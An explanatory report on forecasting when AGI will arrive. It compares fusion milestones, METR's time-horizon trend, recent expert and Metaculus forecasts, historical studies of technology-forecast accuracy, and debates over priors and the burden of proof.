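Fusion researchers can measure how far they are from some of their goals. A fusion machine heats hydrogen until atomic nuclei merge and release energy. Q is the energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel, so at Q = 1 the two are equal. For machines that confine the fuel with magnets, physicists also multiply the fuel's density, temperature and the time it holds its heat. This "triple product" must reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ for the reaction to sustain itself.

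In fusion research, a known threshold and nearly 30 years of steady growth were not enough to give the right date. From about 1970, the best triple product doubled roughly every two years. In 1996 the Japanese machine JT-60U reached about half the required value, and one more doubling at that rate would have reached it before 2000. But the next step required a far larger machine. ITER, an international project in France that aims for Q = 10, plans to begin running on full fusion fuel in 2039. The British machine JET reached a Q of 0.67 in 1997 and never beat it, although it set a record for total energy in 2023, its last year.

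Laser fusion was the first approach to pass Q = 1. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. In April 2025 a shot of 2.08 megajoules released 8.6, a Q of 4.1. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and a power plant would need around ten shots a second, while the facility fires a few hundred a year. Endurance has improved in a different kind of machine. In February 2025 the French machine WEST held its hot gas for 22 minutes, but without the fuel mixture that a power plant would use.

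The strength of this evidence depends on the hypothesis. The laser results practically prove that a controlled fusion reaction can release more energy than the fuel receives, so anyone who doubted this should now consider it much more likely. They are much weaker evidence that a plant will sell electricity at a profit within ten years, because we would expect the same results if the engineering took another 40 years. A profitable plant must also have walls that last and make its own tritium, one of its two fuels. The triple product doesn't measure progress on either requirement.

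### METR's time horizons

AGI has no equivalent of Q, so forecasters have looked for a substitute. The most popular is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and the model usually works several times faster.

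METR's January 2026 table lists a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few long tasks.

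A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

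Other estimates of the doubling time differ, mainly because they cover different years. In METR's January table, the doubling time was about six and a half months for the whole period since 2019 but only three months since 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Errors in the human times seem to matter less. When ErnestScribbler (2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) allowed for uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

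The tasks are a greater limitation. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a computer can check. METR times people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague might need much less. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people still share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

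For its November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From a trend to a date

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster must decide what horizon would be enough. The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours and assumes the trend continues.

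| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.1 | 8 months | 15 months |
| One working year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three working years | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
| A 40-year career | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

The measurement error that ErnestScribbler found would shift the dates in the third column by about four months. The choice of row shifts them by up to two and a half years. We can't tell from METR's data which row is right, and it may be that none is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an AI that could replace a company's programmers.

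Kokotajlo first set the requirement at three years, measured at 80% reliability, then cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The same model also raised the measured trend, so it moved his forecast twice, and the two pieces of evidence are unlikely to be independent.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the problem affects every measure of AI. A higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but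 no scale measures how much better, so nobody can use one to work out how much further AI must improve to reach AGI.

Data from real work put the starting point much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon in that data is a few hours, while METR's is a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

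Some of this gap was predictable, since METR bases its task times on newcomers, and an expert can be as much as ten times faster. If the lower horizon also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would add only 18 months to the wait. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than projected. If he is right, the benchmark trend is the wrong trend to extrapolate. Four months is too short to settle that, and OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled over the seven months to October.

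### What forecasters now expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts. The first milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The second is AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The table compares these forecasts with others.

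| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably in 2027 |
| Same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a simple conversation test, exams and a video game | – | August 2028 |
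| Same | "General" AI, which passes a harder conversation test and can assemble a model car | – | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord, in Forethought | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science and technology | – | Median 2038 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers, published in 2026, answers from December 2024 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | No major disruption to science | Median 2042 |
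| Same | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Same | Median 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

The panel's answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Its experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so only half of the 80% falls by then. If the other 40 points are spread evenly over the years to 2100, AGI becomes more likely than not around 2062. If half of those points fall in the 2050s, it does so around 2055. Both dates are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

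### Why informed people differ by decades

If two people's forecasts are decades apart, they must disagree about at least one of three things: the definition of the technology, the prior, or how to read the evidence.

The forecast depends a good deal on how the technology is defined, as the 56-year gap between the two milestones in AI Impacts' survey suggests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, so even the best AI yet can fall short of that standard.

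Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between forecasts. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's, yet its members give it a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel's answers imply 40% by 2050. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI all answered the same question about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians still differed widely, although Ord points out that their distributions overlapped a great deal.

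The panel answered in April and May, so newer evidence may explain part of the gap with it. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the use of AI in research probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful.

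Readers of this report changed their forecasts by very different amounts. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the whole group now expects one in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, because what the companies were saying had already led him to expect results like METR's. His follow-up, *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report "is missing too much".

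These reactions could all be consistent with Bayes' rule. Someone who already expected the result should hardly change their forecast, and someone who can't check the evidence should treat it as a claim that may be unreliable. But the readers also disagree about what the result means. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, whereas Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. If spending is the cause, the speed-up is much weaker evidence that AI will soon improve itself.

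Lifland and colleagues support their new dates with several methods, most of which give a date around late 2027. As with the group's earlier methods, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the new methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic.

Small differences in priors and in likelihood ratios also multiply. Suppose one person gives AGI a 5% chance within three years and another gives it 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of 19. If their priors differed about fivefold in odds, as the two in the running case do, a fourfold difference in how they read all the evidence since would explain the rest. They could both be reasonable, and the size of the gap alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

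Ord concludes that everyone should hold a broad distribution, because a narrow one gives too little weight to the possibility that equally well-informed people have better judgment. This is good advice for someone who can't tell whose prior or reading of the evidence is better. It applies less to someone who knows something the others don't, though Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge who has such knowledge.

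## How past forecasts of new technologies turned out

Comparing methods of setting a prior by their track records requires forecasts of many technologies, because a single result barely helps to choose between them. Suppose the technology in the running case fails to appear in the next ten years. A forecaster who started from a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given that outcome a 97.4% chance, and one who used Gott's formula would have given it 87.5%, so the result would favor the first method by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

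### What a fair test needs

To inform a prior, past forecasts must be dated and checkable, and the sample must include forgotten ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast predicted that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast was specific enough to score. It predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but the concentration that year was about 370 and passed 380 about five years later.

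Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, considered predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In 1949 Heinlein had written that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. The researcher who collected the predictions took this to mean commercial travel and marked it wrong. One reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it, which might make him right. Karnofsky had chosen the three writers because they were famous for their fiction, to avoid picking people whose forecasts looked good in hindsight. Another reader pointed out that this may not have worked, because a writer whose imagined future came to look silly might have become less famous.

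A forecast also needs a probability. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they gave each one a 50% chance and a poor one if they gave each 90%. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters rarely gave numbers, and that words such as "likely" can stand for very different degrees of confidence.

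Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin tosses, or make a long list of correct forecasts by choosing safe ones, so a test also needs a baseline to show how hard the questions were, such as a poll of educated people or a simple extension of the trend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to meeting these conditions. He asked experts on politics and economics for probabilities over periods of up to 25 years, and offered fixed sets of answers, so he knew how well random guesses would do. When he published his main results in 2005, few forecasts longer than five years had come due. Accuracy had declined towards chance over those five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people describe the finding.

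### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each one. The five ratings, from best to worst, were "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted an innovation as a success if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

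About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The panel gave some of its highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. It rated human hibernation for months or years lowest, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining only slightly higher. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications succeeded, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this difference to computing already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

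Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each of the 100 innovations on their main list, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, admits that this is ambiguous, but uses another list in the same book to interpret it. That list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have given each innovation on the main list more than 83%. If so, they were far too confident. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with listing innovations as very likely by a given year.

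### Accuracy about dates

Kahn and Wiener got credit for an innovation whether it arrived in 1970 or in 1999. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter rule to about 300 forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event came no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date before or after that date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event comes between 1997 and 2003.

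*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population, energy and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took 81 statements about the year 2020 from works of the 1990s, including one novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology already existed anywhere in the world.

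| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Panel's average rating is "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423 forecasts on many subjects, ten or more years ahead | Same | Better than uninformed guesses; no clear effect of distance |
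| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Tested, on sale or in use by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

Kott and Perconti contrast their 76% success rate with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, and conclude that long-term forecasts can be quite accurate. Most of the difference may come from how the two studies scored forecasts. If a technology forecast in 1996 for 2020 appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they would accept only dates from about 2013 to 2027. The looser rule is reasonable for an army that wants to know what it may face by 2020, but it is a poor test of whether anyone can forecast a date.

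The 76% also covers more than correct predictions of new weapons, because some of the statements say that a technology will *not* be available. One forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected no such guns on aircraft or vehicles, so they could not both be right. Kott and Perconti also removed their forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into "will be available", which makes it impossible to check calibration. They consider their most serious omission to be the technologies that appeared but that no forecaster on their list had predicted.

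Some results recur despite the studies' different rules. The Army's scientists gave forecasts about sensing, computing and communication 87% of the marks, and those about guns, vehicles and armour 65%. Albright's study found a similar pattern. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, though they could not explain this from their data. They found that quantitative methods were best at predicting *when* an event would happen and experts were best at predicting *whether* it would. Mullins likewise found that extending trends worked better than asking experts. These findings favour quantitative methods where a trend exists, though a forecaster must still judge at what point on the trend the technology will first appear.

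Fye et al. and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is evidence against the view that technologists are always too optimistic. But Mullins measures error as the gap between the predicted date and the date when the event happened, so her average leaves out forecasts of events that are overdue and still haven't happened, such as human hibernation. She and her team also failed to verify more than 40% of the forecasts they could otherwise have assessed.

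Forecasts for particular industries have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed five decades of American forecasts. The integrated factory systems of the 1980s disappointed their supporters, while manufacturers adopted the internet in the 1990s far faster than forecasters had expected. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives mobile phones and computers as other successes that surprised even some of the people who built them.

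### The record on AI

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were similar to other people's, and recent predictions were similar to old ones that had already failed. They concluded that the experts were adding little.

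That is a fair criticism of the experts, but the repeated "20 years" is weaker evidence of error than it seems. Someone who believes the technology has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median wait of 20 years, no matter how long people have already been trying. She would have given 50 years of failure a probability of 18%, so that outcome is not very surprising. The 95 predictions also all concern the same event, so they are far from being 95 separate tests. The early ones all turned out wrong together, when the same few decades passed without human-level AI.

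Forecasts about AI benchmarks are more useful for this purpose because they can be checked quickly and there are more of them. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on four tests a year later. They expected a score of about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model scored 50%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

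The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a tournament it held in 2022. Participants estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median was 8.6% among subject experts and 2.3% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that its newer expert panel still appeared to substantially underestimate progress on benchmarks.

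*AI 2027* made the opposite mistake. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario covers less than three years, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would take until about the middle of 2029. Publishing such a grade is good practice and rare, but this one covers only one year of a scenario whose most important claims concern later years, and the graders had written the scenario themselves.

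The experts on the panels expected slower progress than occurred, while the best-known scenario expected too much. These errors concern test scores and company revenues, not the arrival of AGI, so they don't justify averaging the two to forecast when AGI will arrive.

AGI does not exist yet, so forecasts of when it will arrive can be compared only with later forecasts. In 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus's question about the first general AI system was later than 2040. By early 2025 it had fallen to about 2031, and by the end of that year it had risen to about 2033. A forecaster who expects her date to move earlier next year should move it today, so we would expect reversals like this from someone who uses evidence well, although people often treat them as a sign of incompetence. A long movement in one direction, like that from 2021 to 2025, gives more reason to suspect that forecasters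 are using evidence badly, though a run of real surprises could also produce it.

A forecast's median also moves later simply because time passes without the technology appearing. The invented forecast in the first table of this report had a median of year 28. If ten years pass without the technology and the forecaster learns nothing else, 90 of the 100 percentage points remain, and the median moves to year 30. So a forecaster whose date moves back two years over a decade may not have changed her mind.

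Hoga and Lehmann suspect a bias in how forecasting websites reward people. If a website scores a forecast when the event happens, someone who predicted an early event gets her reward soon, while someone who correctly predicted a long wait has to wait for hers. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 10% chance of appearing in the next ten years and a 20% chance of appearing in the ten years after that. Her honest probability for the whole period is 30%. The site will score her by the square of her error, but she cares twice as much about a score she receives after ten years as about one she receives after twenty. To get the best result by her own lights, she should report

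$$\frac{0.30+0.10}{1+0.10}=36\%$$

Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in data from Metaculus that forecasters respond to incentives of this kind. They conclude that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance of an early arrival. It is unclear how much this affects any one AGI date, and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated progress on benchmarks, so adding a few years to every forecast would not be a reliable correction.

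### Experts close to success

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers' latest glider had produced far less lift than they expected from the published tables, and they were thinking of giving up. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur recounted his forecast in 1908 and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

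In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Two of his colleagues had split the atom with a particle accelerator the year before. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's reactor produced nine years later.

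These stories show that a leading expert can be very wrong about a technology that is close, so an expert's "not for fifty years" is not conclusive. The two men were wrong for different reasons. Bad data discouraged Wright, and he and his brother replaced it within months by testing wings in a wind tunnel. Rutherford was right that firing particles at atoms one at a time uses much more energy than it releases, but he had not thought of the method that worked. A forecaster's list of hypotheses can likewise omit the correct one.

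Stories about experts who wrongly dismissed a technology don't show how often experts make such mistakes. Suppose experts in 100 fields each say that some technology is fifty years away, and three of those technologies appear within ten years. Writers will repeat those three stories because they are surprising, and ignore the other 97 forecasts. A reader who knows only the stories will think that expert pessimism is nearly always wrong, when only 3% of the forecasts in this example failed so badly.

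Forecasts that seem too optimistic are just as easy to find. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. It took until 2022 for a laser experiment to get more energy out of a fusion fuel pellet than the laser put in, and there is still no fusion power plant. In 1976 American planners estimated how soon a demonstration plant could run at several levels of funding, with a date around 1990 for the most generous. Congress later provided less than the level at which they expected no plant at all, so the lack of a plant doesn't refute their early dates, which people often quote without the funding condition.

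To measure how often experts are wrong in either direction, a researcher has to start with their predictions and then check the outcomes. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) did this for predictions by Americans. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. General technical expertise helped a little at best, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. These results therefore don't suggest that outsiders would have done better than experts such as Rutherford.

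### A back-test from 1920

None of these studies scored the rules for setting a prior that people now apply to AGI. Albright, Wise, and Kott and Perconti scored individual people's predictions. Fye and colleagues and Mullins compared broad types of method, such as asking experts and extending trends. Gott tested his formula, but on plays and political leaders, which already exist and all come to an end.

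Davidson has proposed a back-test on technologies that people expected in 1920. A researcher would list them from documents of the time, apply a rule to each using only what people knew then, and count how many had appeared by later dates. The rules predict such different counts that even a rough count would be informative. Here is how many of 100 technologies would be expected to appear under each first-trial probability, assuming yearly trials, one virtual success, and serious work on all of them beginning in 1920.

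| First-trial probability | Expected successes after 33 years | Expected successes after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 97 | 99 |
| 1/50 | 40 | 67 |
| 1/100 | 25 | 50 |
| 1/300 | 10 | 25 |
| 1/1,000 | 3 | 9 |

Kahn and Wiener's list covered 33 years, so it can be compared with the 33-year column. Their 45 successes correspond to a first-trial probability of about 1/41, well above the 1/300 that Davidson prefers for AGI. Kahn and Wiener wrote their list before they knew the outcomes, which Davidson could not do with his list of scientific achievements. But they deliberately chose innovations they thought very likely, and many were improvements to things that already existed, such as lasers. Their 45% success rate is therefore probably too high for an ambitious technology that nobody has yet made work. It still counts against Laplace's rule with yearly trials, which predicts 97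 successes, even though the list was, if anything, too favourable to the rule.

In a back-test from 1920, the researcher would already know which technologies succeeded, and might unintentionally assign television a high first-trial probability and weather control a low one. She could avoid this by fixing one rule for the whole list in advance, or by asking people to rate each aim's difficulty from a description that hides its outcome. Many of the technologies would also depend on the same advances in electronics and chemistry, so 100 of them would provide less evidence than 100 independent cases.

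The test could refute a single number much more easily than a range. Walley's range for the running case is 0 to 12.5%, so a researcher who collected many searches that had gone 70 years without success could refute it only by finding that more than one in eight succeeded in the following decade. By contrast, either too many successes or too few would refute a forecast of 2.6%. The test could not refute scenarios without probabilities, because their writers never said how often to expect them to come true.

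## Whether a late date is the default when evidence is thin

Many people assume that a technology is far off until someone shows otherwise. In the running case, they are probably right about the next ten years, since even Gott's formula gives only a 12.5% chance of success in that time. People disagree about how far below 12.5% a forecaster's default should be, and about who has to produce the evidence.

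### The sceptic's case

The argument for a late default is that any technology that exists today first appeared in only one of the decades in which people wanted it. Someone who predicts that a new technology will appear in the next decade is picking one decade out of many, so she needs evidence for that decade in particular.

People who make such predictions also have a poor record. Inventors and investors gain from saying that a breakthrough is close, and most bold claims of any kind turn out to be false. A sceptic can reasonably doubt a new claim before finding a flaw in it, just as a banker can doubt that a start-up will be the next Google before reading its business plan. Defaulting to a late date also protects people from being swayed by vivid stories.

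This is a good argument against believing that the technology will appear within ten years, but a weaker one for giving that outcome a tiny probability. Perhaps only five in every 100 claims that a technology is ten years away come true. Someone who believed them all would be wrong 95% of the time, but 5% is still about twice the 2.6% that a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives in the running case.

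### What "far away" implies

A technology could first appear in any of many decades, so it is unlikely to appear in any particular one. This applies to the 2190s as much as the 2030s, so it gives no reason to think the later decade more likely. "Not within ten years" is more likely than "within ten years" because it covers many decades and the possibility that the technology never appears.

A low figure for every decade also commits the forecaster to a very long wait. If the chance of success is 1% in each decade that begins without it, the cumulative probability reaches one half only after 69 decades:

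$$1-0.99^{69}\approx 50\%$$

If a technology has a 0.1% chance of appearing each decade, the median wait is about 6,900 years. Few people who call a technology "far away" have evidence that it will take even 700 years. A forecaster can avoid this result by assigning a large probability to the technology never appearing, or by expecting the chance to rise once researchers have solved some earlier problem. Either view may be right, but each is a claim about the technology and needs support just as a near date does.

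People's idea of a late date also changes. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that before ChatGPT, a "short" forecast for advanced AI meant 10 to 20 years. Many firm defenders of "long" forecasts now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Anyone who treated the older long forecast as a neutral default was relying on a view that many of its defenders have since dropped.

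### A dispute about 1%

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how the two sides argue. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) looks for the weakest assumptions that would justify worrying about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people will eventually build it and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards. He claims that a reasonable person must allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions.

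An AI researcher who comments as fergusq replied that the chance of general intelligence arriving in any single decade is "way less than 1%" and that there is little evidence to raise it. fergusq thinks today's language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. The researcher also argued that most of the ideas behind these models are old, and that the only major innovation of the past decade was the transformer, the design they have used since 2017. fergusq also pointed to Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. The field seemed to be moving fast then, but another century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

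Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that follows surprising progress, when a fair number of experts think it may be close, than in a decade before any such signs. He thinks Lovelace should have considered her own time unusually promising and still been about 99% sure that progress would soon stall. He also stressed that saying something has a 1% chance of happening is very different from saying it will happen.

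Someone could accept his floor and still think superintelligence is probably centuries away, because a constant 1% chance every five years gives a median wait of about 345 years.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether current methods lead to superintelligence. If they do, the chance of success within ten years might be 20%. A forecaster who rules out every other route can then put the overall chance at 1% or less only if she is at least 95% sure that current methods won't lead to superintelligence. David Mathers, another commenter, doubts that anyone should be so sure about a hard question on which other capable people disagree. fergusq calls this an appeal to authority and would rather judge the arguments. Mathers replies that people's judgements of arguments are fallible too, so a forecaster should allow for the chance that she has misjudged them.

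Mathers also offers a rough prior. He starts with a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years, which is 2.5% a decade if spread evenly, and divides it by five for the coming decade to be cautious. The resulting 0.5% is below Chappell's floor, but Mathers thinks it is high enough to worry about. Like any even spread over dates, this estimate depends on the window he chose.

Yarrow Bouchard, a third commenter, complains that such estimates are unfalsifiable. If ten years pass without AGI, someone who said 2% and someone who said 0.002% can both claim to have been right, because the outcome would favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. Bouchard is right, but the objection applies equally to the sceptic's number and to Chappell's.

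Mathers's appeal to other people's judgement is reasonable if those people have some relevant skill. Bouchard doubts that they do, because AGI forecasters, unlike climate scientists, have no tested body of results to support them. Mathers concedes that it is hard to say how much deference they deserve. That uncertainty makes 95% confidence hard to justify on either side.

### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

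Holden Karnofsky addressed the sceptic's argument at length in a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. He was defending his forecasts of transformative AI, by which he mainly meant AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. He estimated a chance of more than 10% that it would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky thinks people who react to a claim with "that's too wild" are usually relying on a prior. They have found a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely, and they want evidence strong enough to overcome this. In Bayesian terms, the burden of proof is the likelihood ratio needed to get from their starting probability to the claimed one, and it varies enormously with the starting probability.

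| Starting point | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every century is equally likely to be the most important, in a civilisation that lasts billions of years | Below 1 in 10 million | 15–30% | Over 1.7 million |
| A 10% chance that a civilisation spanning the galaxy begins within the next 100 centuries | 1 in 1,000 | 15–30% | 180–430 |
| Davidson's prior, for 2036 | 8% | More than 10% | At least 1.3 |
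| Davidson's prior, for 2060 | 13% | About 50% | 7 |
| Davidson's prior, for 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |

The starting points in the top two rows concern a different claim, that this is the most important century in history. Karnofsky says this objection once troubled him more than any other. He replies that our century is far from typical. If civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, we live very near its beginning, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. As one reader pointed out, transformative AI could also arrive this century without making it the most important one, so the objection does not apply to a forecast of dates.

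Davidson's prior is much more relevant to the question, and it requires only a modest likelihood ratio of 7 or 8, which a few independent signs of progress could provide. The comparison is slightly inexact because Davidson was forecasting AGI, which transformative AI might not require.

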